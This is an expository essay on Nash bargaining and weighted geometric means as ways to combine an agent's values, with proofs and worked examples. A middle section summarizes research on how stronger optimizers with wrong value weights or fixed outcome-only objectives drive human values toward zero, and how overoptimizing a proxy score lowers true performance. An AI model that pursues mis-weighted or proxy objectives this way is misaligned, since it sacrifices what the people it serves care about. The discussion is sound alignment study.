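# Nash bargaining and the geometric mean as rules for combining the components of value

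## How a weighted sum can abandon a small concern

Nash bargaining is a rule for picking one outcome on behalf of several parties who want different things. The American mathematician John Nash published it in 1950, with two people negotiating a deal in mind. Each person's gain is the amount by which the deal beats having no deal, and the rule picks the deal that makes the product of the gains as large as possible. Philosophers and AI researchers have since applied the same arithmetic inside a single agent. Someone may care about family, work and music, or may half-believe two moral theories that disagree, and each concern can play the part of a negotiator with a claim on what the agent does. When some claims are stronger than others the product becomes a weighted one, and maximizing it comes to the same thing as maximizing a weighted geometric mean. (The plain geometric mean of two numbers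 is the square root of their product, so 4 and 9 have a geometric mean of 6.)

Adding is the more familiar way to combine values. The agent scores each option on each value, multiplies each score by a weight for how much that value matters, and takes the option with the highest total. A theorem published by the economist John Harsanyi in 1955 supports this method. If a group and all its members choose consistently between gambles, and the group never turns down a change that helps someone and hurts nobody, then some weighted sum of the members' utilities describes the group's choices. But the theorem does not determine the weights or guarantee any member a minimum level of utility.

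Scott Garrabrant's *Respecting your Local Preferences* (2022) describes an agent in which two-thirds wants to save the world and one-third wants to play video games. The world-saving part first proposes to take all of the agent's time because it is larger, but the two parts end up bargaining instead. Maximizing a weighted sum would give the world-saving part all of the time, provided each extra hour is worth as much as the one before.

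### Components, utilities and the frontier

A *component* is one of the values, moral theories or concerns that the agent combines, such as a person's love of music. Each component has a *utility function*, which represents its preferences over outcomes and lotteries with numbers. A *lottery* is a set of outcomes, each with a probability, such as a coin toss between a concert and a silent evening.

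Lotteries give the numbers their meaning. Suppose the music component assigns 0 to the silent evening and 1 to the concert. If it ranks a record at home equal to a fair coin toss between the two, then the record gets 0.5. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that such numbers exist for any preferences that satisfy four consistency axioms. The zero and the unit are still arbitrary, as they are for temperature. Utilities of 10, 15 and 20 describe the same musical preferences as 0, 0.5 and 1. So we can't tell from a utility of 15 for music and 0.5 for family which of the two is doing better.

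A component's *weight* is its share of the influence, and all the weights add to 1. A weighted sum multiplies each component by its weight, and a weighted product raises each component to the power of its weight.

The *feasible set* contains every combination of utilities that the available options, and lotteries over them, can produce. If an agent has one free evening and can go to a concert or a family dinner, it can reach (1, 0) or (0, 1), with music listed first, and by tossing a coin it can reach (0.5, 0.5) in expectation. The *Pareto frontier* is the part of the feasible set where one component's utility can't rise unless another's falls. Doing neither, at (0, 0), is off the frontier. The concert and the dinner are both on it even though each leaves one component with nothing, so being on the frontier is a rather weak recommendation for an outcome.

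### A budget for three values

Suppose an agent has a budget of 1 to divide among three components with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Returns are linear, so each component's utility equals the amount the agent spends on it. Spending a hundredth of the budget adds 0.005 to the weighted sum if it goes to the first component, 0.003 if it goes to the second and 0.002 if it goes to the third. These figures stay the same however much the first component already has, so the agent maximizes the sum by spending the whole budget on the first component and nothing on the other two, for a total of 0.5.

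The weighted product behaves differently because any component with zero gain makes the whole product zero. (Here the fallback is spending nothing, so a component's gain is just its utility.) The agent maximizes

x₁^0.5 × x₂^0.3 × x₃^0.2,

where x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the amounts spent. At the maximum, moving a little money from one component to another must make no difference, and for this product that requires the ratio of weight to spending to be the same for all three. The split is 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. By the standard of the weighted sum this sharing has a real price: the total falls from 0.5 to 0.38, about a quarter.

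With diminishing returns, the weighted sum spreads spending more widely. If returns follow a square root, a component that receives a quarter of the budget already has half the utility it would get from the whole. The first hundredth spent on a neglected component therefore raises its utility, and so the weighted sum, by a lot. The best split is proportional to the squares of the weights, which gives shares of roughly 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. The third component gets about half of what its weight might suggest, but still a substantial share. For returns between linear and square-root, the utility from spending x is x raised to a power between 1/2 and 1, and the split depends heavily on that power.

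| Returns to spending | Effect of doubling the spending on a component | Split under the weighted sum | Split under the weighted product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | utility × 2 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 |
| Power of 0.9 | utility × 1.87 | 0.994, 0.006, 0.0001 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 |
| Square root | utility × 1.41 | 0.66, 0.24, 0.11 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 |

Diminishing returns do not always prevent a weighted sum from neglecting a small concern. In the middle row, returns diminish, but the third component still gets about one ten-thousandth of the budget even though it has a fifth of the weight. The choice between adding and multiplying matters most where returns are close to linear.

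In the linear case, the component with the largest weight gets the entire budget, however small its lead. Weights of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 still give everything to the first component, and with exactly equal weights the sum is the same for every way of spending the budget, including an even split. The result also depends on the arbitrary choice of units. Tripling the third component's utilities changes none of its preferences, but it raises that component's multiplier in the sum from 0.2 to 0.6. The whole budget then moves to the component that had been getting nothing. So a weight in a sum has no definite meaning until somebody fixes the units. The ranking under a product does not depend on the units, because tripling one factor multiplies the product by the same number for every option.

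### When are returns close to linear?

Returns surely diminish for most of what a person does in a week. For example, the tenth concert is worth less than the first. The case for linear returns is stronger when an agent controls resources on a very large scale. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill make this case in Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay on how hard it would be to reach a near-best future.

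On a linear view of value, each parcel of resources contributes independently of what happens in the others. There must then be some arrangement of matter that yields the most value per unit of resources, and the best possible future repeats that arrangement as many times as possible. The arrangement might be a planet, or a brief experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. Anything else the agent might have cared about would use resources that could have gone to more copies. Value also grows in proportion to scale, so with 20 billion galaxies within reach, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value.

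Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that even if value has an upper limit, returns could still be nearly linear over the range humanity can affect. If the limit applies to the value of the universe as a whole, and the universe is enormous and holds many other civilizations, then everything humanity could do moves the total only a tiny distance along the curve, and a curve looks straight over a short enough stretch.

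The budget example shows the same effect if each component already has 100 units from elsewhere and its utility is the square root of its total. The agent's budget of 1 takes a component from 100 to at most 101, which reduces the benefit of extra spending by only half a percent. The weighted sum therefore goes back to giving the first component everything. The product of gains over the starting position still divides the budget almost exactly in the proportions 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Diminishing returns protect a small component only when the agent's decision is large compared with what the component already has.

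The argument doesn't cover every view with diminishing returns. Returns would flatten on a view where the limit applies to the difference humanity makes and is low enough for humanity to get near it. Moorhouse and MacAskill think such views face major problems, but they don't rule them out.

### What a stronger optimizer changes

A careless or weak agent often leaves something for its minor concerns by accident. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) makes this exact by defining optimizing power. An optimizer starts from a probability distribution over states of the world and shifts it towards states that score well on its target. At zero power the distribution doesn't change. As power grows without limit, the probability of scoring within any given distance of the maximum approaches 1. One of the paper's examples, the Boltzmann optimizer,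 multiplies the starting probability of each state by e^(k × score), where k is the power, and rescales the results so that they add to 1.

We can apply this to the linear budget with four options: everything to the first component, everything to the second, everything to the third, or a 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 split. Their weighted sums are 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.38. An agent with no power picks at random, so the third component can expect 30% of the budget. When the agent's power, k, is 10, that share falls to 7%, and at k = 100 it is about a millionth. The weights are the same throughout, but a more powerful agent is better at finding the option with the highest sum, which was always to give everything to the first component. With square-root returns and every split available, the same increase in power would lead the agent to settle on 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11, so the harm comes from combining power with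 near-linear returns.

Greater power also tends to bring new options, which can promote one component of value without the others. Philosophers disagree about whether a good life consists in pleasant experience, in satisfied preferences or in goods such as friendship and knowledge. Forethought points out that this disagreement has little practical effect at present, because money, health and education serve all three. A civilization able to design new kinds of minds could produce bliss without friendship, or satisfied preferences with hardly any experience. The components would then compete for the same resources far more directly than they do now.

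This becomes more troubling if the agent's weights differ from those of the people it acts for. Cross and colleagues consider an agent that cares about every attribute that humans care about and always prefers more of each, but trades them off at different rates. Such an agent will end up on the Pareto frontier, but they prove that it could be anywhere on it, because each point on the frontier maximizes some function that increases in every attribute. In their example, an agent running a restaurant cares about the number of meals and customer satisfaction. Under one possible trade-off, it maximizes meals and gives up satisfaction entirely. Winter Cross observes in a companion essay, *When is Unlimited Optimization Catastrophic?*, that the attributes could equally be the values of different people.

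The theorem establishes that bad trade-offs exist, but Cross and colleagues leave open how likely training is to produce one. The loss to humans also depends heavily on the shape of the feasible set. In another of their examples, humans value 2a + b while the agent values a + 2b. If a and b share a budget of 1, the agent puts everything into b, and humans get 1 when they could have had 2. If the frontier is instead a quarter circle, so that each attribute gets harder to increase the more of it there is, the agent's choice still gives humans 80% of their best result. If humans need both attributes, so that what they value is more like a × b, the agent's all-b choice under the shared budget is worth nothing to them. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this multiplicative picture plausible for the value of the future. In their toy model, with five independent factors each drawn uniformly between 0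 and 1, the factors average 0.5 but their product averages about 0.03.

Other work supports the more general point that competence can make a flawed objective more harmful. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove that under certain conditions a sufficiently capable agent brings about catastrophe by pursuing a fixed objective that scores only outcomes, while random or simple behaviour is safe. In their example, a robot controlled by an untrained network falls over and lies there, while a superintelligent robot with an arbitrary objective would rearrange the world to suit that objective. They also prove that the right limit on capability yields valuable outcomes. Their result concerns objectives that carry too little information about what the designer wants, and wrong weights are only one way for that to happen. *AI Alignment Is Neither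 Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites experiments by Gao and colleagues in which stronger optimization of a stand-in score first improved the true measure of performance and then reduced it.

People also weight their values differently from one another. In *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024), Joe Carlsmith asks whether most humans are "paperclippers relative to each other" if extreme optimization for slightly wrong values produces a future as worthless as one full of paperclips, the stock example of a pointless AI goal. An agent with all the human values in different proportions would be a test case for that worry, although Carlsmith guesses that a great many humans would do far better than paperclips.

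## The Nash bargaining rule and its derivation

An agent can stop a large concern from taking everything by multiplying gains, splitting every budget equally, or maximizing the smallest gain. The case for multiplying comes from *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950). Nash listed conditions that a reasonable settlement between two people should meet, then proved that exactly one rule meets them, which is to maximize the product of the two people's gains.

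Nash wanted to work out what bargainers such as an employer and a union could each rationally expect to get. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, distinguishes this predictive reading from one that treats the rule as advice an arbitrator would give. The second reading matters more when the parties are components of a single agent, because there may be no haggling to predict. On that reading, a good arbitrator must be able to accept each condition, which is a slightly different test from whether hard bargainers would obey it.

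### Nash's problem

Two parties can cooperate in more than one way. Nash sets each party's utility to zero at the disagreement point, the outcome where they don't cooperate, so a party's utility equals its gain from cooperating. The units of each utility function are still arbitrary.

Nash assumes that the feasible set is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Allowing lotteries ensures this, since a coin toss between two outcomes lies halfway between them on the graph. The set must also be compact, meaning that it is bounded and includes its edge, so that a best point exists. At least one feasible outcome must leave both parties better off than disagreement.

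Lotteries make the last requirement easier to meet. In the choice between the concert and the family dinner, no sure outcome benefits both music and family, but the coin toss benefits both in expectation. Nash explicitly allows fair bargains in which the parties agree on a lottery and only one of them benefits in the end.

### The four conditions

The first condition is that the rule never selects an outcome if another feasible outcome is better for both parties.

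The symmetry condition requires equal gains when the two parties are in identical positions, meaning that swapping them leaves the feasible set unchanged. Nash justifies this by assuming that the parties are equally skilled at bargaining, while for an arbitrator the condition is a matter of impartiality.

Another condition, *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, requires the rule to keep picking the same outcome if some of the other options become unavailable. Nash argued that two people who would settle on a certain bargain when every option is available should be willing to agree beforehand to rule out some of the others. That agreement turns the original problem into the smaller one, so the two problems should have the same answer.

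The remaining condition is scale invariance, which requires that multiplying one party's utilities by a positive number not change the outcome the rule picks. Nash builds this into the set-up instead of listing it with the other conditions, while Roth (1977) states it separately in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*. The weighted sum violated this condition in the budget example, where tripling one component's utilities moved the whole budget.

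### The proof

Let (a, b) be the feasible point with the largest product ab among those where both parties gain. Only one point can have this property. If (2, 6) and (6, 2) were both feasible, each with a product of 12, then a coin toss between them would give (4, 4), with a product of 16. A coin toss between any other two tied points would also give a point with a larger product.

Nash first rescales the utilities, dividing the first party's by a and the second's by b, where (a, b) is the point with the largest product of utilities. This divides every product by ab, so the same point still has the largest product, and its coordinates are now (1, 1).

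In these units no feasible point has a sum above 2. Suppose there were one, say (2, 0.2), with a sum of 2.2. Its own product is only 0.4, which is no threat to (1, 1). But the set is convex, so every point on the line from (1, 1) to (2, 0.2) is feasible. A tenth of the way along is (1.1, 0.92), with a product of 1.012. That is more than 1, which contradicts the choice of (1, 1) as the point with the largest product. In general, going a fraction t of the way towards a point (x, y) gives a product of

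1 + t(x + y − 2) + t²(x − 1)(y − 1).

If x + y is more than 2, the middle term is positive, and it outweighs the last term for small enough t because t² shrinks faster than t.

So the feasible set lies on or below the line where the two utilities add to 2. Since the set is bounded, we can enclose it in a square with one side on that line and (1, 1) at the middle of that side. Swapping the parties maps this square onto itself.

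If the square were the feasible set, the two parties would have to get equal gains, by symmetry. Both prefer (1, 1) to every other point in the square that gives them equal gains, so by the first condition the answer would be (1, 1). The real feasible set is part of the square and contains (1, 1), so by independence of irrelevant alternatives (1, 1) is the answer for the real set as well. Scale invariance lets us convert back to the original units, where the answer is (a, b).

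We also need to check that the product rule meets the conditions. An outcome that gives both parties larger gains has a larger product. If (p, q) has the largest product in a symmetric set, then so does (q, p), and since there is only one maximum, p must equal q. Removing other options doesn't change which outcome has the largest product, and neither does changing units, which multiplies every product by the same number.

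Roth found that the first condition can be weakened to require only that each party gains something, because the other conditions then rule out waste. Suppose a rule picked (3, 4) when (6, 4) was available, and suppose that a party can always throw utility away. Halving the first party's utilities gives a new set that fits inside the old one and still contains (3, 4), because (6, 4) has moved there. Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires the rule to pick (3, 4) again, but scale invariance requires it to pick (1.5, 4), so no such rule exists. An agent that accepts scale invariance, symmetry and independence therefore only has to add the requirement that every component gains something to arrive at the product.

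### Bill and Jack

Nash's example has two people, Bill and Jack, who can swap possessions but have no money. The utility of a collection is the sum of its items' utilities. The table lists the goods in order of how much Bill values them compared with how much Jack does.

| Good | First owner | Utility to Bill | Utility to Jack | Owner under the Nash rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book | Bill | 2 | 4 | Jack |
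| Whip | Bill | 2 | 2 | Jack |
| Bat | Bill | 2 | 2 | Jack |
| Hat | Jack | 2 | 2 | Jack |
| Ball | Bill | 2 | 1 | Jack |
| Knife | Jack | 6 | 2 | Bill |
| Toy | Jack | 4 | 1 | Bill |
| Box | Bill | 4 | 1 | Bill |
| Pen | Jack | 10 | 1 | Bill |

Bill gives Jack the book, whip, ball and bat, which are worth 8 to Bill, and receives the pen, toy and knife, which are worth 20 to him, so he gains 12. Jack receives goods worth 9 to him and gives up goods worth 4, so he gains 5. The product of their gains is 60 and the sum is 17.

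The largest possible sum of gains, in the units of the table, is 18. It is reached by giving each good to whoever values it more, so Jack gets the book and Bill gets the ball, knife, toy, box and pen. The whip, bat and hat are worth the same to both, so the sum is 18 whoever has them. If Jack gets all three, he gains 4 and Bill gains 14. If Bill gets all three, he gains 20 and Jack loses 2 compared with not trading. An unscaled sum ranks these trades equally.

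Of these trades, the best for Jack gives Bill a gain of 14 and Jack a gain of 4, for a product of 56. Giving Jack the ball as well reduces Bill's gain by a seventh but raises Jack's by a quarter, so the product rises to 60. Of the remaining concessions, letting Jack keep the knife takes the least from Bill for each unit Jack gains. But it would halve Bill's gain and raise Jack's by only two-fifths, so the product would fall to 42. The Nash rule therefore gives Jack the ball but not the knife. It compares proportional changes in the two gains, whereas maximizing their sum compares absolute changes.

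We can also check the proof on these numbers. If we divide Bill's utilities by 12 and Jack's by 5, the chosen trade becomes (1, 1), with a sum of 2. The trade with gains of 14 and 4 has a sum of about 1.97, and the one where Jack keeps the knife, with gains of 6 and 7, has a sum of 1.9. No trade has a sum above 2, so maximizing the plain sum in these units also gives Nash's trade.

The Nash outcome always maximizes some weighted sum of the gains, but nobody knows the right multipliers until the problem is solved. Here they are 1/12 and 1/5, one divided by each person's gain. Harsanyi's theorem left the multipliers open, and the Nash rule in effect determines them separately for each problem.

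Nash also considers the case where Bill and Jack have enough money to make payments to each other, and a unit of money is worth one unit of utility to both. They should then make one of the trades with a total gain of 18 and use a payment to ensure that each gains 9, which raises the product of their gains to 81. When money can be transferred freely, maximizing the sum and maximizing the product select the same trades of goods, but only maximizing the product determines how the gain is divided.

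### More components and unequal weights

Roth points out that the result also holds for more than two parties. With n components, the symmetric Nash rule maximizes the product of all n gains.

Most agents don't care about all their values equally, so symmetry is the condition they are likeliest to give up. Kıbrıs reports that if we drop it and keep the other three, we get the weighted Nash rules, which maximize

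g₁^w₁ × g₂^w₂ × … × gₙ^wₙ,

where g₁ is the first component's gain and w₁ is its weight. Anbarci and Sun (2012), in *Asymmetric Nash Bargaining Solutions*, credit these rules to Harsanyi and Selten (1972), in *A Generalized Nash Solution for Two-Person Bargaining Games with Incomplete Information*, who were studying bargainers without full information. A much simpler derivation followed in Kalai (1977), *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining*, which also interprets the weights as numbers of copies of each party. None of this tells an agent what its weights should be. Symmetry was the only condition that fixed them, and without it they have to come from somewhere else, such as the agent's confidence in each of several moral theories.

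Suppose Bill has a weight of 2/3 and Jack 1/3. The rule then selects the trade in which Bill keeps the ball, with gains of 14 for Bill and 4 for Jack. If the weights are reversed, the best agreement is Nash's original trade except that they toss a coin for the knife. Bill's expected gain falls from 12 to 9 and Jack's rises from 5 to 6. Small changes from equal weights make no difference because the goods can't be divided. The original trade is best for any weight on Bill between about 0.44 and 0.55.

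### The logarithmic form

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and a larger number always has a larger logarithm. So maximizing the weighted product is the same as maximizing

w₁ log g₁ + w₂ log g₂ + … + wₙ log gₙ,

as long as every gain is positive. This is a weighted sum after all, but a sum of log gains instead of gains. An extra unit for the first component adds about w₁/g₁, so it counts for less the more that component already has. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a 1% rise in the first component's gain matters as much as a 2.5% rise in the third's.

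Logarithms also give a second route to the rule, which *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions* (Nakada and Nakamura, 2025) sets out for any number of parties. Suppose the agent has a single consistent ranking of outcomes and always picks the highest one available. Suppose also that the ranking is continuous and puts one outcome above another whenever it is better for everyone. Scale invariance means that changing the units of one party's gains, for example by multiplying them by 3 in two outcomes, doesn't change the order of those outcomes. On a log scale, this multiplication adds the same amount to both. The order of two outcomes can therefore depend only on the difference between their logs, and the only rankings that meet these conditions are weighted sums of logs.

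The log form shows why the weighted product split the budget the same way no matter how quickly returns diminished. If utility is spending raised to the power 0.9, its log is 0.9 times the log of spending. Every term in the sum is multiplied by the same factor, so the best split doesn't change.

It does move if returns diminish faster for one party than for another. In an example from Kıbrıs, the European Union and a candidate country negotiate over a tariff, t, between 0 and 1. The Union's utility is 1 − t and the candidate's is t. With equal weights, the Nash rule sets t at 1/2. If the candidate's utility is instead the square root of t, the log of its utility is half the log of t. This lowers the tariff to 1/3, just as halving the candidate's weight would.

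A party with a curved utility function like this one dislikes risk, and it does worse under the Nash rule as a result. Kıbrıs notes that negotiators can therefore benefit from pretending to be less risk-averse than they are. An agent combining its own values is more likely to misjudge the curvature of a component's utility function than to misrepresent it, and such a mistake can distort the outcome much as a wrong weight would.

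### The disputed condition

Independence of irrelevant alternatives is the condition that critics attack most. Steinerberger (2026), in *A Metric on Solutions of the Bargaining Problem*, traces the criticism to Luce and Raiffa's *Games and Decisions* (1957). Nakada and Nakamura quote a later version from the economist William Thomson, who asks, supposing most of the removed options had favoured one party, "why should the compromise be prevented from moving against him?" Nakamura (2025), in *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives and generalized Nash bargaining solutions*, similarly objects that the condition requires the same choice even when the missing options would have changed the balance of power.

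For example, suppose the feasible set is a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2), where (0, 0) is the disagreement point. The Nash rule picks (0.5, 1), which gives each party half of its maximum. Now suppose that every outcome worth more than 1 to the second party becomes unavailable. The Nash rule still picks (0.5, 1), but the second party now gets its maximum while the first still gets only half of its own. The second party's payoff is unchanged even though every outcome removed was better for it than (0.5, 1).

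The best-known alternative is the rule Kalai and Smorodinsky proposed in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (1975). It takes the largest gain each party could get without pushing anyone below the disagreement point, and picks the highest outcome that gives every party the same fraction of its own maximum. In the full triangle, it also gives (0.5, 1). After the cut, each party's maximum is 1, and the outcome moves to (2/3, 2/3). Steinerberger proves that the two rules never differ by more than this in a two-party problem, once each party's maximum is scaled to 1.

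Kalai and Smorodinsky keep the other conditions and replace independence with *monotonicity*, which requires that a party not end up worse off when new options appear and the other parties' maximum gains stay the same. The Nash rule breaks this condition. In a smaller, symmetric set with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0), (2/3, 2/3) and (0, 1), both rules pick (2/3, 2/3). Adding the option (0.5, 1) and the lotteries it makes possible gives the same set as the cut triangle. Both parties' maximum gains are still 1, but the Nash rule now picks (0.5, 1), so the first party loses a quarter of its gain.

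| Corners of the feasible set, besides (0, 0) | Nash rule | Kalai–Smorodinsky rule |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), (0, 2) | (0.5, 1) | (0.5, 1) |
| (1, 0), (0.5, 1), (0, 1) | (0.5, 1) | (2/3, 2/3) |
| (1, 0), (2/3, 2/3), (0, 1) | (2/3, 2/3) | (2/3, 2/3) |

The last two rows also give Kıbrıs's proof for the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. Symmetry and the absence of waste fix the answer in the smaller set at (2/3, 2/3). Under monotonicity, neither party can lose when the set grows. The point (2/3, 2/3) is still on the Pareto frontier, so neither can gain without the other losing, and the answer must stay there.

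When the parties are an agent's own values, the agent must choose which condition to give up. Monotonicity seems attractive, since it would be odd for the agent to serve music less well because it found better ways of serving family. But the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which satisfies monotonicity, is sensitive to options that the agent would never take. The first row of the table differs from the second only by adding outcomes that give the second party more than 1. The rule picks none of them, yet the first party gets 1/2 instead of 2/3. An agent could discover a way to serve one value extremely well that would ruin the rest, decline to use it, and still have to shift its whole plan towards that value.

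The Nash rule also requires less knowledge. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1953) describes independence as a kind of "localization", explaining that the answer depends only on the shape of the frontier near the chosen point (the passage is quoted in the 2010 course slides of the same name). An agent that keeps finding new options far from its current plan can therefore ignore them if they don't change the frontier near that plan. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, it would need to know the best possible outcome for each of its values, which may be unknown for something like knowledge or happiness. I think this makes the Nash rule the better choice for a single agent, though not by a lot.

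The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules are more closely related than their conditions suggest. Nakamura weakens independence so that it applies only when the parties' maximum gains are equal to one another both before and after options are removed. The rules that satisfy this weaker condition and some standard ones form a family, with Nash at one extreme and Kalai–Smorodinsky at the other. Each rule in the family scores an outcome by a weighted product of the fractions of their maximum gains that the parties receive. The Nash rule uses equal weights for every outcome. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule uses the weights that give each outcome its lowest score, so all the weight goes to the party with the smallest fraction.

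A sum of utilities can also be made scale-invariant. In *Rational Bargaining*, Peitler (2024) objects that the Nash rule can rank a coin toss between two outcomes above either outcome, and defends a rule that rescales each party's utilities to run from 0 at the disagreement point to 1 at its best outcome, then maximizes their sum. Rescaling fixes the units, which was one of the problems with the weighted sum, but the rule can still neglect one party. Steinerberger considers feasible sets with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and a point just above (1, 0), say (1, 0.01). The rescaled sum is 1.01 at the last point and at most 1 at the other corners, so the first party gets its maximum utility and the second gets a hundredth of its maximum. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules both give each party about half of its maximum.

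## What the geometric mean guarantees each component

Since a single zero gain makes the whole product zero, the Nash rule picks an outcome in which every component gains whenever such an outcome is feasible. People usually mean this when they say that a geometric mean won't drive any component to zero. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because even a gain of one billionth satisfies it. If the agent can use lotteries, we can prove a more useful *floor guarantee*, that each component gains at least its weight times the largest gain it could have had. For example, a component with a weight of 0.2 gets at least a fifth of its largest possible gain.

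### Ranking outcomes by the product

Nash's rule picks a single outcome, but the same product can also rank all outcomes, in which case economists call it *Nash social welfare*. Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura derived it from axioms in 1979, and *Multi-User Dueling Bandits* (Ahmed and Ghasemi, 2026) lists four. The ranking must respect Pareto improvements, ignore irrelevant alternatives, treat all parties alike (anonymity) and not jump when utilities change slightly (continuity). A plain sum would also satisfy all four if the parties' utilities came in a common unit, so the product stands out only because they have no such unit.

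Without a common unit, the ranking also needs a reference outcome. *Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control* (Shilov, Elokda and colleagues, 2025) starts from the requirement that the ranking of two outcomes depend only on the parties' utilities in those two. Suppose music's utility is 10 in one outcome and 30 in the other, while family's is 7 and 4. Since each scale has an arbitrary zero and unit, we could rewrite these as 0 and 1 for music and 1 and 0 for family. The agent can then tell only that the two components disagree, and has no basis for weighing one's gain against the other's loss.

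Adding a third outcome as a reference changes this. If music's utility there is 5, its gains from the other two outcomes are 5 and 25, and the second gain is five times the first whatever zero and unit we use. When Shilov and colleagues let the ranking depend on a fixed reference outcome, their conditions lead to ranking outcomes by a weighted product of the gains over it. Their reference outcome must be at least as bad for every party as any other available outcome. Nash's disagreement point needn't be that bad, because his rule excludes outcomes that leave a party below it.

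### Between the sum and the minimum

The geometric mean belongs to a family called the power means. The power mean of order p is

(w₁g₁^p + w₂g₂^p + … + wₙgₙ^p)^(1/p).

With p = 1, the formula gives the weighted sum. It is undefined at p = 0, but it approaches the weighted geometric mean as p approaches 0 and the smallest gain as p falls towards minus infinity. *Improved Algorithms for Nash Welfare in Linear Bandits* (Sarkar, Pandey and Chowdhury, 2026) uses p to set how heavily the parties with the smallest gains count.

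The table shows scores for two outcomes for a pair of equally weighted components, one with gains of 100 and 0 and the other with gains of 10 and 10. The last column uses the earlier budget, with linear returns and weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

| Rule | p | Score of (100, 0) | Score of (10, 10) | Split of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 1 | 50 | 10 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Square-root mean | 1/2 | 25 | 10 | 0.66, 0.24, 0.11 |
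| Geometric mean | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 0 | 10 | 0.42, 0.32, 0.26 |
| Minimum | −∞ | 0 | 10 | equal thirds |

The sum and the square-root mean choose (100, 0), and the other three choose (10, 10). For any positive p, a large enough gain for one component makes up for the other getting nothing, but under the geometric mean no gain is large enough. To beat (10, 10), the gain must exceed 20 under the sum, 40 under the square-root mean and 10,240 when p is 0.1.

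*From Fairness to Efficiency in Repeated Bilateral Trade* (2026) derives the same dividing line from axioms. For two traders sharing a surplus, it sets two conditions on how the score scales and requires the score to be zero whenever one trader takes everything. Only the power means with p at or below 0 meet these requirements. If we instead of a zero score require only that a transfer towards equality never lower the score, every p up to 1 is allowed, including the plain sum. So an agent can have a mild preference for equality and still abandon a component.

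The last column shows a drawback of setting p below 0. The budget shares match the weights at p = 0 but move towards equality as p falls, and the minimum doesn't depend on the weights at all. Below 0, the choice also depends on units again. *FairFRESH* (2026), which presents a system that recommends food to households, tests this. It forms simulated households from survey respondents, assigns each food to at most one member, and then doubles or halves one member's utilities without changing what that member likes.

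Doubling one member's reported utilities changed 35% of the assignments under the sum and raised that member's true utility by 16%. Halving them changed 41% of the assignments under the minimum rule, where small numbers make a person look badly off, and raised the member's true utility by 13%. Under an approximate version of the Nash rule, rescaling changed at most 1.5% of the assignments, and the member gained nothing. Those changes came only from the order in which members made their first picks.

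According to Shilov and colleagues, the right rule depends on which comparisons the agent can make. If it can compare the sizes of different components' gains, their axioms lead to a weighted sum. If it can only tell which component is worse off, they lead to the minimum. The product is the rule for an agent that can make neither comparison.

### Deriving the floor

Let g₁, g₂ and so on be the gains at the Nash outcome, and h₁, h₂ and so on the gains at any other feasible outcome. Lotteries make the feasible set convex, so the agent can move a small fraction t of the way from the Nash outcome to the other one. This changes the log of the first component's gain by about t(h₁ − g₁)/g₁, and likewise for the rest. The Nash outcome already has the largest weighted sum of logs, so the weighted total of these changes can't be positive. Since the weights add to 1, that means

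w₁h₁/g₁ + w₂h₂/g₂ + … + wₙhₙ/gₙ ≤ 1.

With two equal weights, this is the step in Nash's proof where no feasible point has a rescaled sum above 2.

Now take the outcome that is best for the first component among those that leave no other component below the disagreement point. Call the first component's gain there M₁. No term in the inequality is negative, so the first term alone can't exceed 1. Therefore

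g₁ ≥ w₁M₁,

and the same argument works for every other component.

We can check this on Bill and Jack, who have equal weights. Bill could gain at most 18 without leaving Jack worse off than he would be without a trade, so Bill's floor is 9, and the Nash trade gives him 12. Jack could gain at most 8.5, if we allow lotteries, so his floor is 4.25, and the Nash trade gives him 5.

In the linear budget, each component gets exactly its floor, so no better general guarantee is possible. With square-root returns, the same split gives them about 71%, 55% and 45% of their maximum utility, well above their weights.

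The inequality also protects groups of components. Suppose three components with weights of 0.1 each all reach their maximum under the same option. If we use that option for the h's, the inequality implies that the three get at least 30% of their maximum on average, although each is individually guaranteed only 10%. *Fair mixing* (2017) studies this property for parties that either like or dislike each option.

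In *Funding Public Projects*, Brandl, Brandt and colleagues (2020) apply the rule to people who pool money for public projects, with each person's contribution as the exponent on their utility in the product. They prove that the rule never has to spend anyone's contribution on projects worthless to that person. So if an agent divides a budget this way, we can think of a component with a weight of 0.2 as contributing a fifth of the money. That fifth goes only to projects the component values, and components that value the same project share its cost.

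### The floor as an axiom

Another way to protect small components is to pick one at random, with probabilities equal to their weights, and maximize it without leaving any other below the disagreement point. A component with a weight of 0.2 would get its maximum gain a fifth of the time, so its expected gain would be at least its floor. Anbarci and Sun turn this into an axiom for two parties, *weighted midpoint domination*, which requires each party to gain at least as much as it would on average from a draw that gave the winner its maximum gain and the loser nothing. They prove that only the weighted Nash rule satisfies both this axiom and independence of irrelevant alternatives.

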